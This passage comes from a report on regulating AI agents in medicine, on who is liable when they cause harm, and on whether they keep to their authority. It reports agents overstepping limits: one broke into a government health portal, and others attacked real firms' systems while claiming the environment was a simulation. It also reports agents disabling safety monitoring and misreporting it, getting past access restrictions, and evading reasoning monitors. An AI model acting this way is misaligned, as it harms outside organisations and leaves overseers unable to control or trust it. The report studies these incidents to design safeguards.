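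The condition also concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer could meet it with an excellent review screen, even if doctors at a busy clinic approve most drafts without opening the evidence. The guidance considers automation bias, but mainly as a reason to look more closely at highly automated software and urgent decisions.

### The FDA's position on automated prescribing

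The FDA has no separate framework for agents that prescribe. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The FDA's page for the paper states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

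The FDA's discussion paper would place each function on one scale for how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and on another for how serious the consequences of an error could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two of the paper's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection would rank lower in risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. The FDA is therefore at least considering how it might evaluate automated prescribing, instead of ruling it out. It would also test whether agents recognise tool errors and stop for a person before an irreversible action.

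These scales suit agents better than the older exclusion does because they include software that acts. But they don't establish which software the FDA regulates. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that some agents may be devices and others may not, but doesn't explain how to distinguish them. The law firm expects that formal policy could take months or years.

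The paper therefore doesn't settle whether Doctronic needs FDA clearance for its prescription renewals. Under the guidance, software that deals directly with patients and will eventually act without a doctor seems to fall outside the exclusion. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". Such a system is hard to describe as merely supporting a physician. Utah agreed not to enforce its own unprofessional-conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). But a state can't waive federal device law.

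Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and an AI that prescribes resembles both a doctor and a product.

The FDA has cleared an agent from UpDoc that talks to patients with type 2 diabetes and helps manage their insulin within clinical parameters set in advance, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). Innolitics describes it as a language model that handles the conversation and a fixed protocol that handles the treatment, so the clearance is a good precedent for giving agents limited authority but a weak one for letting a language model choose the treatment.

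### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
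- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who can click "reject" but has no time to open the chart arguably lacks that support.

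The Act requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A hospital could therefore let an agent order routine tests by itself if staff can monitor it and stop it. For an irreversible action such as giving a drug, a stop button is of little use unless somebody can press it before the action happens.

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, but an agent that only books appointments usually isn't a medical device. The Act also lists a few other uses as high-risk, including emergency triage and decisions on who is eligible for public healthcare. It exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research, which includes many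 laboratory agents.

The outside body checks the AI Act's requirements during the medical-device assessment, so a manufacturer doesn't need two separate approvals and can combine the paperwork. Device law focuses on evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended, while the AI Act adds specific duties on oversight, data and logging.

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Under the original text, they would start in August 2026 for the separately listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules are still changing, so a manufacturer should confirm the date in the published text.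 In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising device law so that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices.

Human review has different legal effects in the United States and the EU. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. In the EU, the oversight duties apply because a system is already high-risk, and good oversight doesn't exempt the developer from the other requirements.

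### Drug manufacturing

Draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI to the EU's standards for making medicines. It would bar generative AI and large language models from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, an agent could not decide whether to release a batch, even if a person approved the decision. The draft would allow simpler models in critical work if they don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input.

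The draft would permit generative AI in non-critical work if qualified, trained staff remain responsible for checking that its output is suitable. An agent might summarise training material under this rule.

Under the draft, manufacturers that test the simpler models less because a person checks the output would also have to monitor that person's training and performance, as they would for any other manual task. They might also need to have every output reviewed. This is sensible, given how many errors reviewers miss, and manufacturers could do the same for generative AI too.

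The Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025. It was still a draft in late August 2026, when *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026) discussed it. Manufacturers can use it as an indication of what inspectors may expect, but not as a rule in force.

American regulators are less restrictive. In the Purolea warning letter, the FDA required an authorised person from the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects products and procedures, to review and clear what AI agents produce. An American manufacturer can therefore let an agent draft a drug specification if the quality unit reviews it. The EU draft would probably forbid this because a specification directly affects quality.

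Drapeau doubts that reviewing the final document is enough, because an agent that searches ten years of fault records may leave out the most important one. To catch this, the reviewer would need to see the agent's search terms and run their own search.

### One harmful order

Suppose an agent at a hospital drafts a prescription for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole to treat a urinary infection. The patient takes warfarin, and co-trimoxazole can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Another clinic prescribed the warfarin, and the hospital hasn't connected the agent to that clinic's records, so the approval screen shows "no interactions found". A doctor with 40 drafts waiting signs the order, and the patient has a serious bleed.

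| Who | What they control | What could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | The model, its updates and its published limitations | A model more likely to notice that the medicine list was incomplete |
| Developer of the agent | The tools, the checks, the approval screen and the testing | A message that the agent had searched only this hospital's records |
| Hospital | The records the agent can open, its permissions, the choice of reviewers and their workload | A connection to the other clinic's records, or fewer drafts per doctor |
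| Approving doctor | Whether to sign, reject or investigate this order | Asking the patient about other medicines |
| Regulator | The evidence required before sale, and action against unsafe products | A test with incomplete records before the product reached hospitals |

The doctor had the last chance to stop the order but didn't choose the wording on the screen or the number of drafts. The regulator never sees individual orders. The agent's developer may also have limited control over the language model, because the model's supplier can update it. Covington reports that the FDA's discussion paper would still require the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product.

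In a laboratory, the institution has the role a hospital has in patient care, and the scientist who approved the work has the doctor's role. If an agent ruins a patient's only biopsy sample through faulty pipetting, the scientist may have approved the experiment but not the way the agent handled the sample. Device regulators often have no role in laboratory research, so the institution's committees and safety officers matter more.

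American law has few rules written specifically for compensating patients harmed by an agent's action. A patient could sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence, and might also sue the developer over a defective product. California bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The doctor, hospital and developer can still argue that one of the others was at fault.

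The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Negligence claims against the doctor or hospital still depend on each country's law.

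### Delegating the action and keeping the blame

The German doctors and nurses whom Mache and colleagues interviewed expected to remain responsible even when an agent did the work. One doctor said it wouldn't be possible to tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." Doctors tended to talk about being accountable for a bad outcome, while nurses more often talked about having to notice the problem, intervene and face the patient.

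Some also expected to lose control over their work as systems made more decisions. One nurse worried about never being finished, because an agent could still be running after the shift ended. Others thought their role would change but not become less important, because they would supervise the agent and handle unusual cases. They were generally more willing to delegate scheduling and documentation than clinical judgement, and they wanted clear rules on what an agent could do alone.

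The interviewers gave everyone a description of agentic AI beforehand, and the study doesn't show how German courts would assign liability. But it does identify a practical problem for hospitals. Staff who expect all the blame may recheck everything and lose the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Should the approver answer for it?

The best argument for holding the approving doctor responsible is that the doctor is trained and can examine the patient and refuse the order. Patients also need an identifiable person who can explain the decision. If a signature carried no responsibility, doctors would have less reason to read what they sign, and the approval step would become a formality.

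This argument is strong when the error is visible. A doctor who signs a tenfold overdose shown clearly on the screen should answer for it, whoever drafted the order. The argument is much weaker for the antibiotic, because the screen was falsely reassuring and the missing record was outside the hospital, where greater liability would not have helped the reviewer see it. The studies of human review also suggest that conscientious people miss many errors, so blaming the reviewer each time would not fix the cause.

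### Should the hospital or the developer answer for it?

The hospital chooses the agent, gives it permissions and decides how many drafts each doctor reviews. It can also find patterns across thousands of orders that no single doctor would notice. Drapeau points out that an organisation can, without changing the model, turn a drafting agent into one that starts work automatically, and argues that this change needs a new assessment. Only the organisation can make sure the assessment happens.

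Hospitals can fairly say they can't inspect a commercial language model or test every update. A small clinic may have no one who could evaluate an agent. That is a good reason to limit its responsibility for hidden software faults, but the clinic still decides whether to buy the agent and which actions to switch on.

Provider groups made a similar argument to the FDA in October 2026, saying that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of their generative AI devices because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A developer can also fix a fault once for every customer, whereas each hospital would have to discover it separately.

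The groups have an obvious interest in moving liability away from their members, though that doesn't make them wrong. The better objection is that a developer doesn't control how each hospital uses the product. If a hospital ignored the developer's requirement for a complete medicine list, it would be unfair to hold only the developer responsible. Developers who were liable for every local mistake might also withdraw useful products or charge more than small clinics could afford.

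Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls seems fairer than assigning it all to one party. In the antibiotic case, the developer would answer for the misleading message, the hospital for the missing connection and the workload, and the doctor for anything a reasonable doctor would have asked before signing. However, an injured patient could then face three defendants who blame one another. A hospital could reduce this problem by compensating the patient first and then recovering a share from the developer under their contract. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, list accountability and liability among the leading concerns in the 58 sources they reviewed, but only 12 of those dealt with agents in the strict sense. There is little experience yet to show which arrangement would prevent the most harm.

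If an agent acts without a doctor approving each case, there is no approving doctor to hold responsible. Before switching the agent on, a hospital should therefore name the people who set the agent's limits and record the evidence they relied on.

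## Do agents keep to the limits of their authority?

An agent can stay within the limits people have set for it and still do something none of them wanted. Suppose a doctor comes back from leave to 300 unread laboratory results and tells an agent to "clear the backlog of results". The agent uses credentials that the clinic created for office staff, so it can mark results as reviewed, close cases and message patients. The doctor wants it to file the unremarkable results and list the others by urgency. Instead, it marks all 300 as reviewed, closes 40 cases and tells patients that everything is fine.

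### Permission, instruction and intent

The software permits one set of actions, the wording of the instruction covers a second, and the doctor meant a third. They overlap, but not completely:

| Action | Software permits it | Wording covers it | Doctor meant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a normal, unchanged cholesterol result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark a high potassium result as reviewed | Yes | Yes | No |
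| Close the case of a patient waiting for a second biopsy | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Tell a patient that all their results are normal | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Correct a patient's address | Yes | No | No |
| Alert the doctor on call to a dangerous potassium level | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fetch a missing result from another hospital | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent overreaches if it takes any of the four actions marked "No" in the last column, and a permission gate that enforces only the first column would allow all four. In the last two rows, the risk is that the agent does too little. An agent that follows the wording too literally might file the dangerous potassium result without alerting anyone, and the missing result stays missing because the agent has no tool for fetching it.

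It is hard to write permissions that allow only what the doctor meant. The clinic could take away the tools for closing cases and messaging patients, which the job doesn't need. But the first two rows use the same tool, and whether the doctor would want the agent to use it depends on the result. A rule could let the agent file only results within the laboratory's normal range. But if a woman's haemoglobin fell from 15 to 12.2 grams per decilitre, many laboratories would still report that as normal, even though it could mean she is bleeding. The doctor would probably notice the fall, though she might never have thought to mention it in an instruction.

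Salerno and colleagues found that software developers were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

### A research task that ended in a government system

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal without an account or password, retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server.

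OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

A request to research spending doesn't authorise anyone to break into a server. A weakness in the portal made the break-in possible, so the agent could do more than either organisation realised. A list of approved websites might not have helped, because a researcher would include a public source of Medicare statistics on it. The gate would have had to distinguish ordinary use of the site from an attack on it. The agent was also an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

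The breach went unreported for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The agency noticed the email nearly 36 hours later. If the agent had altered the statistics, researchers could have been using false figures for months. The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

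Of the incidents described here, this one is the closest to biomedicine, because it began with an ordinary question about health spending.

### Ordinary instructions treated as permission

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. In the first, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told not to send messages during an earlier search of the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to disable the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring to match another version, then told the user it had not.

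ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that disabling the monitoring might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

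Agents could exceed their authority in similar ways in clinical work. A nurse might tell an agent not to send any messages while it searches old charts, and the agent might later turn off the alerts that tell doctors about critical results. Or a manager might ask it to make one clinic's order form match another's, and it might remove an allergy check that the second form lacks.

In the long term, clearer instructions might help if the agents were overzealous in following instructions, but probably won't if they tend to evade monitoring. In either case, a hospital can stop the agent's account from changing alerts and monitoring, so it doesn't have to know which explanation is right before it acts.

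An agent may also receive conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access.

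OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it. A leaked drug target would be just as hard to take back. In a clinic, a doctor might tell an agent to prepare drafts only, while a protocol in the patient's file requires sending every result within 24 hours. The agent needs to know that the doctor's instruction takes precedence, or at least know to ask.

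### Exercises that reached real organisations

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

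Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and treated it as a permitted target, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

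Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In replays, stronger evidence made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

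A third model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real. This may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote, and attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. One set of its automated monitors reviews models' reasoning after the fact. In a later test, these monitors also accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk, and so missed the Mythos 5 incident.

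Hospitals also test software on copies of their systems, with invented patients. If somebody leaves such a copy connected to the real pharmacy, an agent could send real orders while reasoning that the patients don't exist. The hospital should therefore block the connection rather than rely on telling the agent that it's a test.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and that seems reasonable for most clinical work. But OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal apparently without being asked to attack anything.

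### How often agents overreach

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases similar to these four incidents and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

Deliberate tests can measure how often agents exceed their authority, but only in narrower situations. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would act in real systems, and even weaker evidence of how they would act in a clinic.

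Lee, Banerjee and Lee ran a test that is much closer to ordinary clinical work, and several models often looked up patient identifiers they didn't need. But the agents only read data, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would close a case or message a patient without authority.

A clinic could measure how often an agent takes unintended actions by giving it 100 old tasks, with the instructions exactly as staff wrote them, on an isolated copy of the record. Two clinicians would mark each state-changing action as intended or not. If the agent took 400 such actions and four were unintended, the rate would be 1% of actions. If those four came from different tasks, the rate would also be 4% of tasks, which better indicates how often staff would need to correct something. The test should include vague instructions such as "clear the backlog", because using only carefully written ones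 would make the agent look safer than it is.

### Tying each action to a stated purpose

The remedy that addresses the gap most directly is to write down the purpose and make the agent justify every action by it. In Haryanto's proposal, a responsible person writes a mandate with three parts. For the backlog, they might be:

- **The goal:** help the doctor catch up without any patient missing follow-up.
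- **Hard rules:** file a result only if it is in the normal range and has changed by less than 10% since the last test.
- **Guidance for doubtful cases:** if it is unclear whether a change matters, leave the result for the doctor.

The agent can't write or change the mandate. It proposes an action, such as "file this result", from a fixed list and attaches its reasons and evidence. Ordinary software first checks the action against the hard rules. A second language model then compares it with the goal and the guidance, and can block it or refer it to a person. If an action falls outside the mandate, the agent must stop and send the case to a person named in the mandate.

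This would have prevented much of what went wrong with the backlog. The agent couldn't have closed a case, because no mandate covered that, and the 10% rule would have caught the sudden fall in haemoglobin. But four successive falls of 5% would each pass the rule, and together they would take haemoglobin from 15 to about 12.2. The second model might or might not detect that trend, so the safeguard again depends on a model correctly interpreting what the doctor meant.

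Two mandates can also conflict. The doctor may want the agent to leave doubtful results open, while the laboratory wants every result closed within 30 days. Haryanto would require rules for which mandate takes priority and send irreconcilable conflicts to a person. Nobody has built or tested the design.

### Authority that expires or goes stale

A mandate can have an end date, so that an agent permitted to clear this week's backlog can't keep closing cases after the week ends. Haryanto would also withdraw permission when the supporting evidence changes, for example if the laboratory corrects a potassium result after the agent has proposed to file it.

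Expiry limits how long an agent can misuse its authority, but an agent can mark 300 results as reviewed in a few minutes, well before any sensible deadline. With a very short deadline, the agent may lose access after cancelling an old appointment but before booking the new one. The check for stale evidence works only if the correction reaches the software, and one phoned in by the laboratory may not. Haryanto leaves open how to handle evidence that changes between the check and the action. Somebody also has to protect the record of the limits, as the changed injection limit in Toronto showed.

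### Authority that shrinks when agents delegate

An agent with a large task may divide it among sub-agents. If each one receives all of the main agent's credentials, a sub-agent that only needs to sort results can also message patients. Under a stricter rule, delegation can reduce authority but never add to it:

> sub-agent's authority = main agent's remaining authority ∩ what the subtask needs

When an agent gives work to sub-agents, the software has to divide the agent's remaining allowance among them. Suppose the main agent may still send 50 messages and has three sub-agents. If the software copies the limit to each of them, they can send 150 messages in total without any of them exceeding its own limit. Dividing the allowance into, for example, 20, 20 and 10, and leaving the main agent with none, keeps the total at 50.

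This rule prevents a sub-agent from gaining powers, but it can't correct a main agent that already had too many. The main agent can also drop conditions when it delegates. The doctor might allow messages only to patients who have agreed to electronic contact, and the main agent might pass this on as "message the patients with normal results". Every sub-agent would then stay within its permissions while breaking the doctor's condition. The software should therefore attach the original mandate to each subtask, so that the gate can check it directly.

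### Training models to remember and to ask

An agent that forgets a condition is as dangerous as one that never received it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. Haryanto cites a test of long web tasks in which agents often forgot instructions and, when blocked, repeated themselves until they ran out of steps instead of asking a person.

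Asking early would have helped with the backlog, since the doctor could answer "Should I close cases, or only file normal results?" in five seconds. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred an agent that asked for confirmation at points during a task to one that asked only at the end. They also describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask.

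A model asks for clarification only if it notices that something is unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption that the real company was part of the exercise. More alignment training seems to help. Anthropic found that it reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, although the company could not identify a single cause of the problem. A question is also useful only if the person answers it carefully, but people in Yan's study approved much of the overreach that an assistant proposed.

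### Refusing by default, and what it costs

A gate that refuses by default blocks every action that nobody has explicitly permitted. Hiding tools until the agent needs them works on the same principle. Neither method stops an agent with permission to file results from filing the wrong one. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out autonomously, and to keep a way of halting them.

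Prevention is better than monitoring alone for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may already be complete when monitoring flags it, and that stopping the request doesn't reverse the action.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful because the gate can't block only the bad actions. It blocks a category, and most of the actions in the category may be harmless. Take the backlog of 300 results again and suppose that 240 are in the normal range, with 180 of those having changed by less than 10%. Four of the remaining 60 normal results are important falls like the one in haemoglobin. If the doctor needs a minute per result, the two rules compare like this:

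| What the agent may file | Results left for the doctor | Doctor's time | Important falls the agent files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result in the normal range | 60 | 1 hour | 4 |
| Only those that changed by less than 10% | 120 | 2 hours | 0 |

Under the stricter rule, the doctor spends an hour, mostly on 56 harmless results, to find four important ones. That seems well worth the time. If a third rule also held back results for everyone over 60, the doctor might spend another half-hour and find no other important results.

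Iyer and Suresh Babu measure this kind of drawback with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the software never showed the agent a tool it legitimately needed. A safer route can also take longer, since at their default setting the planner would take up to seven extra harmless steps to avoid a single high-risk tool. The delay hardly matters for a routine job, but it could matter in an emergency department.

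If the limits are too tight, staff may stop using the agent or give it a broader login, which is worse than a moderately generous limit. A gate that blocks even patient registration, as Sankar and colleagues' did, would invite this. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model cautious and has been adjusting them to interrupt less. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents in which the agents often left users to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model, with limited transparency.

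### Better permissions or better models?

One view is that overreach is mostly an engineering problem. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Keeping monitoring settings out of the agents' reach could have prevented the changes that OpenAI found in October. Biomedicine suits engineering controls in some ways, because hospitals already restrict access by role and many useful tasks are narrow. An agent that can only draft orders for one kind of blood test for one clinic's patients has few ways to overreach, even if its judgement is poor.

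The other view is that no set of permissions can cover every situation, so the model itself has to be reliable. Anthropic also argues for this, writing that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". OpenAI describes a run in which each step could look acceptable but nobody would have approved the result. Its model openly explained that it was working around a security check. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. In one missed case, the model had explored other computers without a good reason.

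In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such repairs are enough. He warns that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from agents inside four AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this judgment was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

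METR assessed the risk of catastrophes, not of wrongly closed cases, so its conclusion doesn't show that a clinic's agent is unsafe. But if the risk is low because models have limited ability, it may rise as they improve, even if permissions stay the same.

Better permissions will probably be enough for narrow tasks, where somebody can list the acceptable actions and software can check them. They probably won't be enough for requests such as "clear the backlog" or "research medical spending", because even if a clinic removes the most dangerous tools, it still depends on the model to identify which results the doctor would want to see.

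A clinic should also repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. OpenAI's earlier models stopped trying when restrictions blocked their outside access, so the restrictions seemed to work until a more persistent model spent an hour trying to get past them.
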